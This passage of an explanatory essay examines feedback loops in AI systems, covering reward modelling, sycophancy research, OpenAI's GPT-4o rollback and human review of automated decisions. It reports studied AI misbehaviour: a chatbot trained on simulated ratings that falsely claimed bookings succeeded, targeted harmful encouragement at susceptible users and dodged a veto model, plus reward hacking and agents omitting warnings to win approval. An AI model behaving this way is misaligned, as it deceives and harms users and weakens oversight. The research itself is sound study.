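A failed test usually means that the program is wrong, so changing the program is a sensible habit, but a careful programmer would also check the test against the problem statement. The experiment shows that models can give bad feedback too much weight. However, the feedback came from a computer and the researchers had broken it on purpose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an agent that reads accurate counts of replies from real people.

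*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) put the flaw in the model's written instructions instead. Models initially exploited the flaw 50–70% of the time, but having them criticise their own answers and then rewrite the instructions typically reduced this by more than 90%. The café's instruction, "get as many replies as possible", would be harder to repair because it contains no mistake for the model to find, so somebody has to ask what the café wants the replies for.

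### How comparisons become a reward

In the slow loop, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for fitting the scores to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 75% of people prefer A to B, the formula requires A's score to be 1.1 points higher than B's. If people split evenly, the scores are equal. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score measures how well an answer does against other answers, not why people liked it.

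Gao and colleagues found that training a chatbot too hard against these scores can make its answers worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in counselling and creative writing.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop in a Meta product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta went through 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025. After each version, the team collected conversations, asked trained annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, fitted reward models to the rankings and trained the next version. The team also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples because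 the signals were noisy.

To reduce the risk of a poor proxy, the team filtered the comparisons by how much two replies differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour those features. Seven of the eight versions it tested on the public increased engagement, and the best result was a 19.4% rise in what the team calls engagement depth.

Nie and colleagues define their goal as engagement, so the loop worked by their own standard. Each test lasted seven days, too short to show whether people were glad of the extra conversation a few months later.

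### Training against simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the slow loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

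In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or other ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had gone through, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views. It encouraged users who wanted to hear that they should take drugs or steal, and it said less about the risks to people who were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. These changes appeared within a few rounds.

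At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. That is implausible in a therapy-like conversation, where many people would value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied that they could make their own decisions.

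Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. Harmful encouragement would have lowered its ratings with most users, so it could get the highest average only by treating the two groups differently. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

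Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. When 2% of users were susceptible, training also barely changed the model's scores on a test for toxic language and on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

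- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made it look safer than it was.
- **Using another model to veto harmful conversations before training.** This helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which the other model was less likely to recognise as harmful.

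Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result wasn't limited to one small model. But no real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules for how users gave ratings. In the smoking example, users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and gave more generous ratings later, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so.

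### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT had stored about each user, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

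Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | People who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

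The testers did not specifically identify sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk before. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's impressions, despite good metrics. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

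People noticed a problem that the numbers did not show, as with the enormous submarine in Battleship Numberline. The A/B test could not settle the testers' concern, because if users preferred agreeable answers, they would rate them higher whether or not the answers were good.

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the update, calling it an early assessment, and did not report results from removing one change at a time. The ratings therefore plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The episode also covers only one turn of the loop, because OpenAI withdrew the model before its more agreeable answers could have much influence on later training.

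In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let people choose between personalities. In the second post, OpenAI went further and committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

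Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI wants, but much harder to use in training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the effects of advice may appear weeks later, when it is difficult to tell which answer helped. A rating arrives immediately and refers to a single reply. They suggest measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's own goals, and offering an optional mode that developers train and evaluate on those outcomes. These measures would still be proxies, and a company would have to follow users for much longer to collect them.

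### When preference training increases agreement

OpenAI's account fits a common explanation of sycophancy: people like agreement, so training on their preferences produces agreeable models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They start with an idealised version of training, in which

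new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × r),

where r is the answer's reward and k is how hard the developer optimises. Answers with higher rewards become more common, and a larger k strengthens the effect.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before preference training, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, and all answers of each type get the same reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)^k. The chatbot then agrees 39% of the time at k = 1 and 76% at k = 5. If only 40% of raters prefer agreement, training at k = 5 cuts agreement to 5%.

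This kind of training can't make an answer more common if the model never gives it. A chatbot that always answered Canberra would keep doing so, whatever the raters preferred. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe optimisation as amplifying a bias in the reward rather than creating one.

Real answers vary, so the majority's preference is an unreliable guide. For example, there might be ten equally common ways to agree. In nine of them, 55% of raters prefer agreement to the correction, but the tenth is so grovelling that only 5% do. The tenth scores so badly that agreement's average reward is lower than the correction's. Very light optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. At k = 1, however, agreement increases, because training has made the grovelling answer rare and now favours the other nine.

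Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions. For example, the user might say she thinks a wrong answer is right but isn't sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

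The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and decreased on the others, which matches the theory. But the reward was higher for correction on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on how large each shift is and what people ask. In the one full comparison, a model trained to maximise the reward was more sycophantic than before that training.

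### Where in training sycophancy appears

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example prompts and answers, and preference training teaches it to favour answers that won a comparison over ones that lost.

The team used three tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third how often it flatters or protects the user when giving personal advice. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

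| Test | Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
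| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. After instruction tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's score for opinions, during a final round of reinforcement learning that used rewards a program can verify.

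The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in at least one case. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral, and Tülu 3 already scored 72.1% after pre-training. It gained another 19.9 points by the end of preference training, and that stage contributed 7.2 of them, more than a third.

Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that was associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly examples from each training stage activated it. Instruction data and preference data activated the pattern to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were all instruction datasets.

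These averages may understate the effect of preference training, in which a model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers scored higher on average for all three models. Yang and colleagues describe the data analysis as suggestive, not proof of cause.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The measurements are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain when preference training amplifies a tendency a model already has, and Yang and colleagues show that their three models had a strong one before preference training. If a reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, preference training should raise some scores and lower others, as it does in the table.

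The papers disagree more about who is responsible for the bias. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the people who compare answers, while Yang and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the instruction data. Yang and colleagues' results cannot fully separate these explanations, because more advanced models that had already been through preference training wrote much of that data. A habit that one company's model learned from human raters could therefore pass to another company's model through the instruction data. Comparing the stages of a single model's training would not reveal this data feedback loop between models.

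Neither paper trained a model on thumbs-up ratings from its own users, so neither directly tests OpenAI's explanation. The evidence does suggest that sycophancy has causes other than preference training, and removing that training would probably leave much of the problem in place.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) reached a more qualified view of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They treated agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or caution. In three sets of comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

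How people gave their judgements also seems to matter. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different examples, so the instructions they received may explain only part of the gap.

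Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They chose 20 values likely to cause this problem and, for each value, trained a small model on rules that promoted it and, separately, on rules that discouraged it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the promoting rules and 36.9% with the discouraging ones. With randomly chosen values, promoting the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

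Most of these scores come from language models acting as judges. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found no study that measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their judge against researchers' labels, and it agreed with the majority label on 92% of 299 examples. This supports using the judge to spot unwarranted agreement, but users may still experience the same answer as tactful, helpful or fawning.

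### Agreement that comes from memory

A chatbot can also become more agreeable without new training when it has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a message written for that person. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

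OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Memory could connect the fast loop to a longer one. If a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief, she may repeat it with more confidence, and the chatbot may then store it as a fact about her and agree again in a later conversation. The experiment used fixed profiles, so it tested only how stored information affects the next answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction.

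## Does having a person review each decision correct the system's errors?

When a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief, there is usually nobody else to check the answer. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have a member of staff review a system's output before the final decision, and some laws require this.

Case review, like the loan officer's decision to approve the stallholder who had missed payments while in hospital, can interrupt a feedback loop only if it meets four conditions:

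1. The reviewer notices that the system's output is wrong.
2. He has information that the system lacks, such as the reason for the missed payments.
3. He has the power to override the output.
4. His correction enters the data that the organisation uses to retrain or judge the system, so that the next model doesn't repeat the mistake.

### Noticing that the system is wrong

Reviewers often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. They may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow bad advice despite evidence against it (a commission error).

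*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists follow bad advice from a real product.

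Training doesn't reliably stop reviewers from being misled by a system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

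The score averages all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But both groups had AI advice, so some of that loss may come from not receiving good advice rather than from believing bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes how to separate the two by counting how often someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong suggestion.

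Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. However, the model was wrong in only 120 readings, so the more useful figure is 10% of those. The same paper presents the model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

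These results differ too much to support a general rate of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

### Knowing something the system does not

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch real errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of pieces of data about a family into a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

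A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used records of 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and compare them with the workers' decisions.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

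Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. A family with a lower score may still need a visit, so the 57% is not an error rate. The study compares workers' decisions with the scores the model should have displayed, which only predict the risk to the child.

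The workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including those the tool had got wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people who started later would do as well.

A later randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), tested whether a similar tool made children safer. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports of possible abuse or neglect. For randomly chosen families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard.

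Teams with access to the score investigated about the same share of families as teams without it. They chose different families, though not simply by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on what the tool left out, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

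The trial measured harm with hospital records, which weren't used to build the tool, so the result doesn't depend on foster care as a proxy for danger. A combined index of hospital visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The trial also compared teams with and without the score, so it shows directly that the tool helped the teams, but only indirectly that they corrected its errors. The trial could not legally or practically include a group in which decisions followed the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better.

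### When a person and an AI do better together

The Colorado result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

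The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
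| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the child-protection results, where workers had information that made them better than the tool on some cases.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, as they do in most case review. They gained 0.19 when people created something such as text or an image, but this gain was not statistically significant. Explaining the AI's advice to people, or showing them how confident it was, made no significant difference.

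Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

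Recent medical trials fit the same pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better ones than the AI alone.

Organisations tend to buy a system for work it does better than their staff, and a reviewer is least likely to improve on the system's decisions in that work. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few very serious mistakes, and these analyses do not measure whether reviewers do this.

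### Using the power to override

Allegheny's workers could overrule their tool and often did. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, examined how this affected Black and White children. They reran their earlier published study with corrected data from the county. To represent the tool acting alone, they assumed the county would investigate every child with a high score.

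| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers kept the gap roughly where it had been before the tool arrived, whereas following the scores would have more than doubled it. Under the simulated policy, the county would also have investigated more children overall, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. If the county had investigated only the children whose scores carried the mandatory label, about a quarter of the total, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

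A smaller racial gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. Both analyses also measure the workers' accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, such as placement outside the home, but workers consider other things when they decide whether to investigate.

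Elsewhere, overrides have made disparities worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrule a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that most research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect.

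Green also argues that requiring a reviewer can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to deploy the system. He writes that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

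In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly object to the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing because it suggests that a system is safe without specifying what the person does or whether it helps. Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a reviewer can keep formal authority while the system influences what she looks at and how confident she feels, so even a conscientious reviewer may have less control than her job title implies.

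The workers in Allegheny and Colorado were more than nominal reviewers because they had training, their own sources of information, and the freedom to disagree. In Colorado, they also discussed each case as a group. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that any system can develop a technical fault, so even a good one needs someone who can contradict it.

Green accepts that better design might help, such as asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. That seems right, given how much the results vary. The Allegheny workers' decisions are good evidence for case review under similar conditions, but they provide little evidence about reviewers who see only a score and cannot check it.

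### Getting the correction into the data

Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". When a person supervises a remote-controlled robot, the robot sends readings to the person, and the person sends instructions back. Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems have no return path like this. A reviewer can change a decision, but the change doesn't routinely reach the system that produced the advice.

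In Allegheny, for example, workers compensated for wrong scores one call at a time, but the technical fault behind them came to light only some time after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the original records, making the errors harder to catch.

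A lending example shows why it matters whether corrections are recorded. Suppose a group of similar borrowers would default 10% of the time at the standard interest rate. The lender charges them more when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher payments raise their actual default rate to 10% plus half the predicted rate. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

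Suppose loan officers recognise the problem for one borrower in five, picked at random for simplicity, and give those borrowers the standard rate. If the lender includes these loans when it retrains, the prediction settles at 16.7%. If it leaves them out as exceptions, the prediction stays at 20%, even though every override was correct. Including the overrides weakens the loop, but two-thirds of the excess remains because most borrowers still pay the higher rate.

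Sometimes the data can't show whether an override was right. If a child-protection worker overrides the system and decides against an investigation, nobody visits, and the child is less likely to enter foster care. The record will probably show that the child stayed at home, whether the child was safe or the worker missed serious abuse. A model trained to predict foster care would learn the same thing from both cases.

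A feedback loop could continue even if reviewers corrected every record. The officer in the urn model of policing makes no mistakes, so a sergeant who checked each of her reports would have nothing to correct, even as the system concentrated her patrols in one area. To find the problem, he would have to compare the number of crimes she found in each area with the number of days she spent there, which he couldn't do from any single report.

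## When does the human reviewer become part of the loop?

A reviewer can correct a system only if her own judgement is sound. If she works with the same system every day, she may gradually start making the same errors it does, even on cases where she hasn't yet seen its answer. If engineers then use her judgements to retrain or test the system, those judgements will contain the errors they were supposed to correct.

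### How a small bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
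2. The researchers trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets, although again only half of them were.
3. Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 rounds and then alongside the network for 300. In each of those 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs.

The people in the third stage changed their answer in 33% of the rounds where the network disagreed, which is ordinary automation bias. More worryingly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted towards "more sad". When they worked alone, they gave that answer 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the network, it made up 50.7% of their first answers in the first 50 rounds and 61.4% in the last 50.

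The network amplified the bias because its training labels were noisy. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time, and when the correct answer is hard to predict from the input, a model makes fewer errors by choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on other labels. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the network's bias was also three points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it gave that answer every time, like the classifier that labelled everyone in the hospital photographs a nurse.

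To compare this with human influence, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people said "more sad" 54.8% of the time and did not significantly amplify the bias. The researchers also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Answers changed after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first 50 rounds to last 50 |
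|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

People drifted partly because the network was more biased than a person, and partly because they believed they were dealing with an AI. Even human answers caused some drift when they were labelled as an AI's.

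Learning from an AI can also help. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing its answer. An algorithm whose answers were about 25 points too high shifted their estimates upwards by about two points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, although people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

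A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. People were asked to pick from six faces the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. That comparison doesn't show whether AI pictures influence people more than similar photographs would.

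Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one pass through the loop. They did not retrain the network on the third group's answers, and they leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

Later work supports the claim that biased AI output can bias people. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people formed first impressions with the help of recommendations based on character descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotypical recommendations increased people's gender stereotyping, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it. The task was different, so this doesn't replicate the result with the faces.

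Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found less carry-over from one case to the next. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect made no significant difference to how people treated the next seven. But three examples are far fewer than 300 rounds, and the participants could look up the answer in the table.

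### A finding that confirms the score

Glickman and Sharot knew the right answer for every set of faces. In child protection, the agency often has only its own workers' findings.

Suppose a tool gives a family a high risk score based on some old records, and a caseworker visits because of the score. She finds very little food in the kitchen. She might otherwise have noted that payday was the next day, but with the score in mind, she records possible neglect. The agency counts this as a correct prediction and trains the next model on it.

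To see how this affects the data, suppose that half of 2,000 families have high scores, but the score doesn't predict which families have serious problems, so one family in ten has one in each half. The agency visits 60% of the high-scoring families and 30% of the others. Its caseworkers notice every real problem in the homes they visit, but in high-scoring homes they also record a problem in 10% of the families that have none.

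| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a serious problem | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Families visited | 600 | 300 |
| Real problems recorded | 60 | 30 |
| Mistaken findings recorded | 54 | 0 |
| Findings per 100 visits | 19 | 10 |

The high-scoring half has 114 findings and the other half has 30. Part of the difference comes from the number of visits, which the agency can correct for, as in the urn model of policing. But the high-scoring families still appear to have almost twice as many problems per visit, because the error is in what the caseworkers wrote down. An auditor who tested the tool against these records would conclude that it worked.

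These numbers are invented, and real caseworkers may be much better at disregarding a score. Beck and colleagues' experiment gives some measured evidence of how errors get past reviewers and into a dataset. People caught 82% of wrong figures that looked like typing errors, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to spot the error.

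If those two extremes were equally common at first, almost four rule errors would remain after review for every typing error. The checked data would then contain few random slips but many repeats of the same misunderstanding, which a model trained on that data could learn as if it were the rule. Beck and colleagues did not train such a model. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one.

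When reviewers had to supply the right figure after rejecting an AI suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no meaningful difference. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

### When a tired approval counts as success

Fatigue can also make a reviewer's judgement less useful as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen with AI agents, which often stop to ask a user for permission. After enough requests, people pay less attention to what they approve.

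Suppose an agent needs a user's approval to tidy a company's shared drive. It could ask to "remove duplicates and free up space", or it could add that two of the folders have no backup. An alert user might question either request, but a tired user is more likely to approve the short one and hesitate over the one with the warning. If the developer counts approvals as success, training will favour requests that leave out such warnings. Later users will then see fewer warnings, so their approvals will be even weaker evidence that a plan was good.

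Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and do not measure it, but they cite evidence for some of its parts. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also tend to prefer and trust sycophantic models. But the paper gives no example of a system that became easier to approve because its developers had trained it on tired people's approvals.

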